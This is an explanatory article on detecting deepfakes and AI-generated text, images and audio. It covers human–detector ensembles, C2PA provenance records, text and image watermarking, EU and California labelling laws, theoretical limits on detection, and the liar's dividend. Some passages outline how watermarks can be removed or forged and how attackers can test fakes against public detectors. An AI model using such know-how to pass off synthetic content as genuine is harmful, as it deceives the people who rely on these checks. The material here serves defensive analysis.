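If people and detectors miss different fakes, combining their judgements should help. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) examines this idea. The researchers became interested in it after a US judge asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces onto his video, and the detectors they tried couldn't classify the resulting videos correctly. The camera moved a lot, and the judge's face was sometimes small or partly hidden.

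Such footage is more typical of what ends up in court than a well-lit interview is. Someone might fake a video of a person entering a building or signing a document, and a guilty person might dismiss a real one as fake. The researchers therefore asked volunteers to film themselves doing everyday things at home and made face swaps from the recordings with publicly available tools. They compared 500 of these fakes and 500 real recordings with 1,000 clearer videos from DF40, an existing benchmark.

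For each collection, 100 people rated 60 videos each, giving about six ratings per video. The researchers trained 95 detectors on older collections or on separate videos from DF40. They combined the ratings by giving more weight to people and detectors that had been more accurate on other videos. The table shows accuracy.

| Who judged | DF40 | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
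| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On DF40, combining people and detectors was clearly better than using either group alone. On the home videos, adding detectors to the people made no real difference to accuracy. The main gain there came from combining several people's judgments, which a newsroom could copy by asking six colleagues to judge a clip separately.

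Most of people's mistakes were accepting fakes, whereas the detectors more often called real videos fake. Judging by the published scores, the combined detectors caught about 85% of the fake home videos but also labeled about 63% of the real ones fake. Such a tool would help anyone trying to discredit a genuine recording in court.

Postiglione and colleagues also counted confident mistakes, which were judgements on a scale from 0 to 1 that were wrong by more than 0.7. People's combined judgements were confidently wrong on 1.0% of the home videos and 1.9% of the DF40 videos. Adding the detectors' judgements eliminated these mistakes.

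Part of this improvement comes from averaging. If people give a real video a 0.9 chance of being fake and the detectors give it 0.4, the average is 0.65, which is still wrong but no longer counts as a confident mistake. This helps if somebody investigates the uncertain cases, but much less if a website removes everything that scores above 0.5.

These were also face swaps made from real videos, so the results may not carry over to fully generated clips like those in DF26. The researchers combined the ratings by formula, whereas a person who sees a detector's verdict before deciding might copy it and lose the benefit of a second opinion.

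### Text

Written text contains far fewer clues for software than a picture does. Many text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. But some people also write predictably, and anyone can reword an AI-written passage. OpenAI released a text detector in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. If ten of a teacher's 100 essays were AI-written, a detector with those rates would flag about three of them and eight human-written ones. Those rates are too old to describe current detectors, but the same calculation still applies. A school that plans to punish students based on a detector's score needs to know how often it wrongly flags writing like theirs.

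## Can marking content at its source replace detection?

Marking content at its source can only partly replace detection. A detector has to work out from an item alone whether software made it, whereas the maker of a camera or an AI generator can add a mark that shows this directly. But people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, and many marks disappear before anyone checks them.

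There are two main kinds of mark. *Provenance metadata* is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that a generator places in the content itself.

### A signed record attached to the file

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can create them.

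Suppose a camera that supports the standard takes the office party photograph. Its software computes a *hash*, a short string of characters that depends on every number in the file. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, and finding another picture with the same hash is practically impossible. The software puts the hash into a record, along with statements about the picture, such as when and where the camera took it. If an AI system made or changed a picture, a field in the record identifies that step.

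The software then signs the record by using a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature from it. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A *certificate* links the public key to a named organisation. C2PA (2025) keeps a trust list of the authorities that may issue certificates. Any organisation that meets the coalition's requirements can join the list. A second list covers services that stamp signatures with the time, so a viewer can confirm years later that a certificate was valid when the record was signed.

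When someone opens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program recomputes the hash and checks the signature and the certificate. If everything matches, the viewer knows that nobody has changed the picture or the record since the signing, and which organisation's product signed it. She doesn't necessarily learn who took the picture, because the core standard leaves out personal identity to protect privacy. The credentials also don't show whether the picture is true, as C2PA's explainer makes clear. A camera can add a valid signature to a photograph of a staged scene.

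If somebody erases a colleague from a picture using a program that supports the C2PA standard, the program can add a new signed record of the change. With other programs, the change may go unrecorded. C2PA gives the example of a person who crops a picture in an unsupported program and then opens it in a supported one, which signs a new record. That record doesn't list the crop, so the viewer has to rely on the last signer to vouch for the picture as it stands.

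Composite pictures require similar trust. The record can include the credentials of every source picture but usually not the pictures themselves, so the viewer can't recompute their hashes. She has to rely on a note that the editing program checked the source pictures when it added them.

### A signal in the choice of words

Metadata is attached to the content and is easily lost, for example when somebody copies a paragraph into an email. A watermark is in the wording itself, so it is copied along with the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an early scheme for doing this.

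A language model writes by scoring every possible next word, turning the scores into probabilities and picking a word at random according to them. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Before each pick, the watermarking software combines the previous word with a secret key to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The software then raises the score of every favoured word by a fixed amount. It makes a new division for the next word, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

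Raising a word's score by 2, as in the main worked example, multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, the model chooses that one 88% of the time. If one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the increase rarely changes the model's choice. The text therefore stays readable, but predictable passages carry almost no watermark.

A reader who has the key doesn't need the model. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, software can rebuild the list of favoured words at each position and count how many the text contains. If the lists favour a share γ of the vocabulary, and G of the text's T words are favoured, the score is:

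z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half of all words are favoured and a text of 200 words contains 130 favoured ones. Someone writing without the key would use about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. The text has 30 more favoured words than expected, so its score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2 standard deviations. On the bell curve, a score that high occurs by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

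Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating any text that scores above 4 as watermarked, which should produce three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. They tried this on about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens each, which contained an average of 159.5 favoured tokens, and detected 98.4% of the passages. The missed passages were all among the most predictable quarter and typically included text the model had memorised from human writers.

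If a website checked 10,000 texts, 100 of them watermarked, a test with those rates would catch about 98 and probably raise no false alarms, compared with hundreds for the weak picture detector in the previous section. But the test only finds texts from models that use this watermark, and the website needs the key for each model.

The calculated false-alarm rate also assumes that the scores of unmarked text follow a bell curve, which they don't do exactly. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score test raises more false alarms than the formula predicts. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compared the scores of 4,000 unmarked texts with the curve and found a maximum gap of 5 to 7 percentage points. That gap may not matter near the middle of the curve, but at a threshold of 4, far out in the tail, even a tiny gap could multiply false alarms.

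Repetition is one reason human writing can be mistaken for watermarked text. If the watermark happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a human biography of Barack Obama will gain a point each time the name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of words only once. Another remedy is to choose the lists of favoured words using several preceding words instead of one, since longer phrases recur less often. But *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that changing one word then disturbs the scores of more neighbouring words, so the watermark is easier to damage by editing.

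A watermark survives editing better in a longer text. For the strictest version of the scheme, in which every word is favoured, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a 1,000-word text would still score 6.3 after somebody who knew the lists changed 200 words in the most damaging way. Changing the same proportion of a 200-word text would lower its score to 2.8. A score of 2.8 or more occurs by chance in about one text in 400, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to accuse anyone.

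### Pictures, sound and video

Unlike words, pixels can be changed slightly. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the image version of SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. An encoder adds the mark to the finished image, and a matching decoder checks for it. Like an adversarial perturbation, the mark is a pattern of small changes meant for a machine.

Because the encoder works after generation, it can mark pictures from any generator, while the text scheme has to intervene at every word. But the encoder must be fast and must not visibly damage the picture. The mark can also carry a short message, which provides more information than a yes or no. The operator still has to choose what counts as a positive result and when to treat the result as inconclusive. Sound and video are also long series of numbers, so an encoder and decoder can handle them in much the same way.

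A little outside evidence suggests that such marks survive some tampering. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five pictures made by Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Google's chatbot Gemini still identified all five as AI-generated, probably because of the invisible mark. But five successes are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. Gemini did much worse on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora.

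A chatbot can also miss a mark made by its own developer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a case in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, confidently said that a Sora video had no Content Credentials, although it carried valid ones from OpenAI. Checking a file's credentials requires a program made for that purpose.

### Why a missing mark proves little

A valid mark is evidence of where an item came from, but a check may find no mark for many reasons. The item may be genuine, a generator that doesn't add watermarks may have made it, a website may have removed the metadata, or the person checking may be using a tool that can't read the mark.

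Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are AI-generated and 33 of those have a readable mark. A detector that reads every mark will find those 33, leaving 67 generated pictures among the 9,967 without a mark. That is 0.67%, compared with 1% before the check. If 99 of the 100 had readable marks, only one of the 9,901 unmarked pictures would be generated, so a missing mark would become useful evidence that a picture is not AI-generated as marking spread. But the remaining generated picture would probably come from someone who had avoided marks on purpose, the kind of person viewers most need protection from.

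Labels may mislead people. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the senator behind a bill on marking warns that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, regardless of whether either is true. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe." Its standard is optional, and the group doesn't want media without credentials to be treated as second-class.

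Marks also do little against suppression. The tenant who asked about leaving her lease already knew that a chatbot had written the answer, so a watermark would not help her notice that the answer left out the penalty clause.

### What happens to marks online

Several audits have tested whether marks reach the people who see the content. In October 2025, the online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

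Indicator's March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

These results seem to depend heavily on which company made the generator. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so all their failures must have involved Google's or Meta's tools, even though Google owns YouTube. TikTok says that more than 3 billion of its videos carry AI tags, but we can't tell how well its labelling works without knowing how many AI videos it missed.

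Platforms often lose the metadata. In a 2025 test recorded in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to several platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to click on the description to read this. Google, which owns YouTube, sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the credentials, as do Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so membership doesn't guarantee that a company's platforms will preserve the credentials.

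Users can also lose the metadata by accident. The Decoder found that whether a Sora video kept its credentials depended on how the user saved the file.

C2PA combines the two kinds of mark. Even after a website has stripped the signed record from a picture, a program can use a watermark in the picture, or a fingerprint computed from it, to find a copy of the record stored online. This works only if the watermark or fingerprint still matches and the platform checks.

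### Forged marks

Somebody passing off a generated picture as real wants to remove the mark that identifies it as generated. To make the picture appear to come from a camera, they have to forge a camera's signed record, which is much harder than removing a mark if the signing keys stay secret. Signed records are therefore better suited to proving that a real photograph is real than to exposing fakes. For example, a human rights group could use them to show that footage of police violence came from a particular kind of camera and that nobody had altered it since.

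However, signing software can have faults. ImgKey's *C2PA adoption status*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source, reports that Nikon suspended signing on its Z6 III camera in 2025 after a flaw was discovered. The affected certificates were marked as untrusted on the trust list until Nikon fixed the camera's software. Withdrawing certificates protects viewers, but presumably also casts doubt on genuine photographs signed with them.

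Someone could also forge a watermark to make genuine content look AI-generated, for example by adding a generator's watermark to a real video of a politician taking a bribe. In the text scheme, a person with the key could make their own writing look AI-generated by using favoured words. This is a reason to keep the key secret, but then only the company that holds it, or people it trusts, can run the test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open both keeping the key secret and making it public.

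Public checking tools are still unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and managed to fool all but one.

### Whether any watermark can resist removal

A watermark that survives compression and cropping may still fail against someone determined to remove it. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions.

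An enormous number of good essays would satisfy a request for, say, 300 words on the French Revolution. A watermark test can flag only a tiny share of them, because otherwise it would raise false alarms on essays written by people. Someone who starts with a marked essay and moves from one good version to another until the result no longer depends on the starting point will almost certainly end up with an unmarked essay. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so the person doesn't need the key.

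The proof assumes that the person can tell whether a version is still good, and that they can make changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to almost any other good version. The first assumption is plausible because judging an essay is usually easier than writing one. The second is more demanding, since the watermark might survive if the changes led only to versions similar to the original. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. In their tests, the method removed three text watermarks, including the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and all the picture watermarks they tried, with only minor loss of quality.

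Watermarks can still be useful. The proof concerns people who set out to remove them, and many who post AI-generated pictures have no reason to try. A watermark can help a platform label those pictures, or help a developer keep AI-written text out of its training data. A serious fraudster may never need to remove a watermark, because it's simpler to use a generator that doesn't add one.

### What European law requires

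Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*. The feasibility qualifier matters most for text, since even the strictest version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermarking scheme needs at least 16 words to reach a detection score of 4.

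The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, gave some providers more time to comply with the marking duty. Generators on the market before 2 August must comply from 2 December 2026, while newer ones had to comply at once (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The extension doesn't cover the other duties in Article 50.

The EU rules include a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Businesses and other professional users must also visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text on matters of public interest that nobody has properly reviewed. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that checking spelling and grammar doesn't count as a review. Satirical and artistic works can carry a less intrusive disclosure, and content made before 2 August doesn't need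 a label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The law doesn't cover purely personal use. It may cover someone who regularly uses AI for economic gain, so a professional fraudster who clones voices might have a legal duty to label the calls. The provider's duty to mark the cloned voice would help the mother in the opening example more, but only if the mark survived the phone line and her phone had software that checked for it.

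The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, which nevertheless warned that overlapping labels and notices could confuse people. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), the Commission and the EU's AI Board have recognised the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't follow it must show that their own methods meet the law's requirements.

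A visible label may not change what people believe or do, as the experiment with a labelled political chatbot showed. Article 50 is mainly about informing people, and the Act deals with manipulative techniques in a separate ban.

### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026. An amending bill, SB 1000, took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The Act originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. It now covers publicly accessible generators of any size, though systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

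California's AI Transparency Act requires providers, where technically feasible, to include a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and sound. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and whether the system made or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures, or direct people to a suitable third-party tool. Unlike the EU's marking rule, these duties don't apply to text. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

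The Act exempts certain minor modifications, which in the June 2026 version of SB 1000 included cropping and changes to brightness, contrast or colour. These changes are usually harmless, but cropping a colleague out of the party photograph would hide her as effectively as erasing her.

Further duties will address some of the failures the audits found. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. Platforms can still fail to read a mark in a company's own format, which is why the June analysis of SB 1000 recommended that generators use the same standards. Makers of cameras and other recording devices will have duties from 2028.

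The rule that most directly addresses unmarked generators also starts in January 2027. Websites that let Californians download generators must not knowingly offer any that don't add the required disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New obligations under the California AI Transparency Act and companion chatbot law*. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't remove copies people have already downloaded, and someone who runs a generator on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off.

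## Why might defence fall behind, and must it?

Defence can fall behind because fakes may become too similar to real recordings for anyone to tell apart, and because new generators keep appearing after developers have trained their detectors. Attacking also often takes fewer resources than checking, and liars can use the existence of fakes to deny real evidence. These problems don't mean that defenders must always lose, but someone who has to judge a single item quickly, with nothing to compare it with, is in a weak position.

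### When fakes and real items overlap

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines two lotteries that produce essays, one human and one AI, and a detector that knows each lottery's probability of producing any given essay. The best the detector can do is choose the lottery more likely to produce the essay it is given. If both could have produced it, the detector will sometimes be wrong, however good the software is.

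*Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how far apart the two lotteries are:

TV = ½ × the sum of |P_AI(x) − P_human(x)| over every possible essay x

The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human essays is 0 if their probability distributions are identical and 1 if no essay could come from both. Suppose every essay is either plain or ornate, and AI writes plainly 55% of the time and people 45% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.10 for each style, and TV is half the sum of these differences, or 0.10. The best detector flags every plain essay as AI-written, so it flags 55% of AI essays and 45% of human essays, a difference of 0.10. No detector can make that difference larger than TV.

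Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a bound on AUROC. On a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of ½ beneath it. A detector's curve can rise at most TV above the diagonal, which adds at most TV to the area. But the hit rate can't exceed 1, and this cuts off a triangle with an area of TV²/2 in the top corner. Therefore:

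AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, no detector can score above 0.595 (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005). Under the bell-curve assumption, the best detector would score 0.57. Catching 90% of AI essays with 1% false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.89. The bound also applies to pictures, voices and videos, because its derivation doesn't depend on text.

The mathematics doesn't show how small TV is or whether it will shrink. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models will bring AI text closer to human text, and acknowledge that this is hard to check. They tested the assumption on an artificial language, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and on four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For GPT-2, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew. But sorting words into five groups discards most of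 the information a detector might use, and GPT-2 is a poor guide to current systems.

Developers also usually train chatbots to be helpful, not to write like a typical person, which may keep their text distinguishable from human writing. Schnell points out that a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language don't draw on one common distribution. This variety makes people hard to imitate exactly, but it also makes detection harder than the bound suggests, because in practice the kind of writer is unknown.

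The bound also gives the minimum TV implied by a detector's score. In the DF26 test, a detector retrained on a different generator scored 0.968 on Grok Imagine's videos, which requires a TV of at least about 0.75 between the real and generated clips. The fakes therefore differed substantially from the real clips, although compression may have caused some of the difference.

### Judging many items together

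Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that defenders often have more than one item to judge. Suppose either AI or a person wrote all 1,000 posts on a social media account. If the two sources differ as in the plain-and-ornate example, an AI account will have about 550 plain posts and a human account about 450, each with a standard deviation of about 16. A defender who classifies accounts with more than 500 plain posts as AI will rarely be wrong, even though a single post provides almost no evidence.

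The same counting argument gives a general result for n independent items:

combined TV ≥ 1 − 2e^(−n × TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.1 per item and 1,000 items, the exponent is −5 and the combined TV is at least 0.986. The best detector's AUROC is then at least 0.99. If the TV per item is half as large, the defender needs four times as many items for the same guarantee. This doesn't contradict the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, which limits what a detector can learn from one observation, because the detection problem changes with what the detector observes, as Schnell explains.

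The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to related items and find that the defender then needs more of them. A bot's 1,000 slight variations of one message may help the defender little more than a single post would. Pooling also works less well if a person wrote half of the posts. And the guarantee applies to the best possible detector, which knows exactly how AI and human writing differ.

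Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooling on passages written by humans and by GPT-2. The AUROC of a simple detector rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. Under the bell-curve assumption, two independent passages should raise it to only about 0.81. The gain may have been larger because some passages appeared in both the training and test pairs. In other tests, longer passages also improved detection, even after software had paraphrased them.

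A platform can pool an account's posts, and a newspaper can pool the pictures a freelancer has sent over several years. A mother who hears her son's cloned voice has only one call. Its many seconds of speech all come from the same voice on the same line, so they are not hundreds of independent samples. A phone company could pool calls from one number to many people, at least until the caller changed numbers. A leaked recording of a politician is often a single clip from an unknown source, so there is nothing to pool it with.

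### New generators and old detectors

Developers have to train a detector before they know what the next generator will produce. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the detector has a fixed threshold and no labelled pictures from future generators. Somebody who wants to pass off AI art as human work doesn't need technical skill, because they can switch to a newer generator.

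Several studies have measured how quickly detectors get worse. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built a detector with an AUROC of over 0.998 on deepfakes of its own time. Its hit rate fell by more than 30% on deepfakes made with techniques from six months later.

*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested detectors on generators in order of release. On average, a detector kept about 54% of its advantage over guessing with each step to a newer generator. At that rate, an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.74 on the next generator, 0.63 on the second and 0.57 on the third. Even the best training method in the study was no better than guessing after three steps.

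*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested existing detectors on 10,866 AI-generated pictures that circulated online from 2023 to 2025 and a similar number of authentic ones from the same years. The detectors caught a smaller share of the fakes from each successive year, while their false-alarm rates stayed fairly stable.

But other detectors hold up much better. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five detectors on the same pictures and compared their AUROCs on images from 33 generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024.

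| Detector | All 33 generators | 14 newest |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.934 |

None of them lost more than six points on the newest generators, and SPAI lost nothing. FOX is the study's own detector, so outside researchers should check its result. The cut-off is the release date of the collection the researchers used to choose each detector's final version, so it doesn't by itself show that the training pictures were equally old.

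Some of the disagreement may arise because some studies report hit rates and others report AUROC. If a new generator's fakes all get slightly lower scores, many may fall below the old threshold even though the detector still ranks them above real pictures, so the hit rate drops while AUROC stays high. Resetting the threshold is much easier than building a new detector.

A generator's fakes may not be harder to detect simply because the generator is newer. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Newer ones tended to be harder, but the correlation (−0.30) was weak and could be due to chance. The reliability of the detector's scores depended on how well it separated each generator's fakes from real items, and the release date added no significant information. On face swaps, which the detector handled well, its scores stayed reliable for methods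 from 2016 to 2023.

Detectors can also catch up. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023) added generators to the training material in order of release, and the final detector was nearly perfect on all of them, including the oldest. In the DF26 study, 71 new fakes were enough to improve a detector on several other generators, though not all. Miyachi and Uys cite research showing that detectors do better on unfamiliar fakes when they are trained on more generators and more varied ones.

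*AI-GenBench* (2025) offers a standard way to measure the remaining gap. It groups 36 generators into nine periods, trains a detector on those up to and including one period, and tests it on those from the next. This imitates regular retraining, so it tests defence in practice more fairly than leaving a detector unchanged for years.

From the evidence so far, detectors seem to fall behind repeatedly and then catch up, rather than fall behind for good. Suppose a new generator appears every six months and developers need two months to collect its output and retrain their detector. The detector is then up to date two thirds of the time, but an attacker can choose to strike during the other third. Because many companies release generators, there may nearly always be one that is too new for detectors to recognise. Late detection can still help a court or a historian, but it can't stop a fraud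 victim from sending money.

Detection would lag behind generation permanently if generators stopped leaving usable traces. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) accepts that no detector can be guaranteed to work on all future generators, because a new design might remove the traces that detectors rely on.

Attackers can also test their fakes before using them. If a public detector catches 90% of a generator's pictures, someone who makes ten versions of a picture has about a 65% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. Results for versions of the same picture probably aren't independent, so the true chance may be lower. A company can prevent this testing by keeping its detector private or limiting the number of checks, but then outsiders can't easily test its accuracy either.

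### Unequal costs

If a fraudster uses cloned voices to call 1,000 people and their bank stops 99% of the frauds, the fraudster still collects money from ten of them, and the bank has ten angry customers. In this sense, the attacker needs only occasional success, while the defender needs to succeed nearly every time.

But attackers have costs too. If each call costs 50 cents and a successful one brings in $1,000, the fraudster needs one success in every 2,000 calls to break even. A defence that reduces the rate to one in 4,000 makes the calls unprofitable without stopping all of them. The fraudster also has to reach the mother, sound like her son, tell a plausible story and get the payment through, and failing at any step stops the fraud. These points are less reassuring when the attacker isn't trying to make a profit, as with a government or a jealous former partner.

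Checking a recording can take much longer than sharing it. Gândul's *Avertismentul unui expert mondial în demascarea deepfake-urilor*, a Romanian news report based on a New York Times article, describes how the forensic scientist Hany Farid examined a video of a missile hitting a building near an Iranian primary school. He first suspected a fake, then checked the shadows, the missile's speed and the delay before the sound of the explosion. He also calculated from the pixels that the missile was about 18 feet long, matching the weapon it was supposed to be. A search of millions of pictures placed the camera on a street near the school.

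Farid watched the video at least 100 times and asked other specialists to check his calculations. He concluded only that there was no convincing evidence of fakery. By then, people had viewed the video at least 1.1 million times.

Retraining people is also harder than updating software. In Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Farid says he no longer trusts his own eyes. Training can help, as the experiments with generated faces showed, and Pal reports in *What happens when AI detectors fail?* (2026) that some researchers now see it as a necessary backup for software. But while a company can update a million phones overnight, a five-minute course for a million people takes about 83,000 hours of their time, and they may need another one when generators change.

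The harm from false alarms also falls mostly on defenders and innocent people. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

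The original essays probably looked AI-written because people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words. But Schnell also describes detectors designed for essays in a graduate admissions test, which separated human and ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. A detector built for one well-defined task can avoid errors that a general one makes, but somebody has to collect suitable examples and test it.

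### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit liars get from the existence of fakes. Once people know that software can fabricate a recording, someone caught in a genuine one can claim it is a deepfake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. Suppose ten of the 100 damaging recordings of politicians in circulation are fake. Viewers who know only this would give a genuine recording a 10% chance of being fake, which benefits the politician caught in it. The more fakes people believe there are, the more plausible the politician's denial becomes. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. A viewer who applied that estimate to every recording would initially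 give a genuine one a 50% chance of being fake.

If cameras had signed 80 of the 90 genuine recordings, those 80 would be hard to deny. But the unsigned recordings would then be ten genuine ones and ten fakes, so the doubt about each would rise from 10% to 50%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this a price on not signing. The added doubt would also affect a bystander who films a crime with an old phone that can't sign recordings.

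Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether false denials work. They suggest that a denial could help a politician either by making voters unsure what to believe or by rallying core supporters against the politician's opponents. Williamson summarises the results in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. Politicians in a scandal kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent. False denials worked with voters of different parties, but less well when there was video evidence. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the benefit.

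The weaker effect for video is reassuring but may not last. Schiff and colleagues first published the paper in 2024, before the generators in the DF26 test existed. Voters who have since seen many convincing fake videos may find it easier to believe that a real one is fake. Researchers should repeat the experiment with current audiences.

A case from Sudan suggests that denials can also fail. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a recording of him was an AI deepfake, but investigations later found it authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared reactions to his post with reactions to one containing an actual deepfake. People trusted Ardol's claim less but were also more uncertain about it. Some replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice. Two posts are too few for a general conclusion, and people who reply to a politician online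 are not typical of the public.

A commander on trial at the International Criminal Court might claim that his voice in a recording of an unlawful order was cloned. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), this claim may have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. Presumably this is because the prosecution then has to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine.

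Efforts to protect people from fakes can increase the liar's dividend. A campaign that teaches viewers to distrust every video may stop some of them from believing a fake, but it also makes them more likely to believe false claims that a real video is fake. Training avoids this drawback if it helps people separate real from fake instead of only making them more suspicious.

### What defenders have on their side

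The limits on detection apply when the defender has only the item itself to examine. Other evidence can make detection much easier. Suppose a mother gets a call in her son's voice, and the total variation distance (TV) between real and cloned voices is 0.1. She asks a question that 95% of real sons and 5% of impostors could answer correctly. The TV between their answers is 0.90. An impostor may have found the answer on the son's social media accounts, so she needs a question whose answer he is unlikely to know.

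Schnell makes a similar point about essays. A detector has to judge a finished text, but a teacher can ask why the student chose an example, then choose the next question based on the answer. Being able to ask questions can't make the best possible test worse, and it may make it much better. But asking requires access to the person or system behind the item, which viewers of an anonymous video don't have.

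A recording's physical setting also provides context for judging whether it is real. In IT Brew's *What Hany Farid knows about defending against deepfakes*, Farid describes how his company, GetReal Security, looks for signs that a voice came from a person in a real space, where movement, surfaces and outside noise affect the sound. A fake has to reproduce all of these effects at once. Farid has a commercial interest in such tools, but he also warns that each method has weaknesses and that there is "no silver bullet".

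The missile video shows how much outside information can help in checking footage. Farid could compare the video with a real street and a known type of missile, neither of which a forger could change. A forger can set a fake on a real street, but other witnesses, satellite pictures or security cameras may then contradict it. There is more of this evidence for an attack on a school than for a private conversation.

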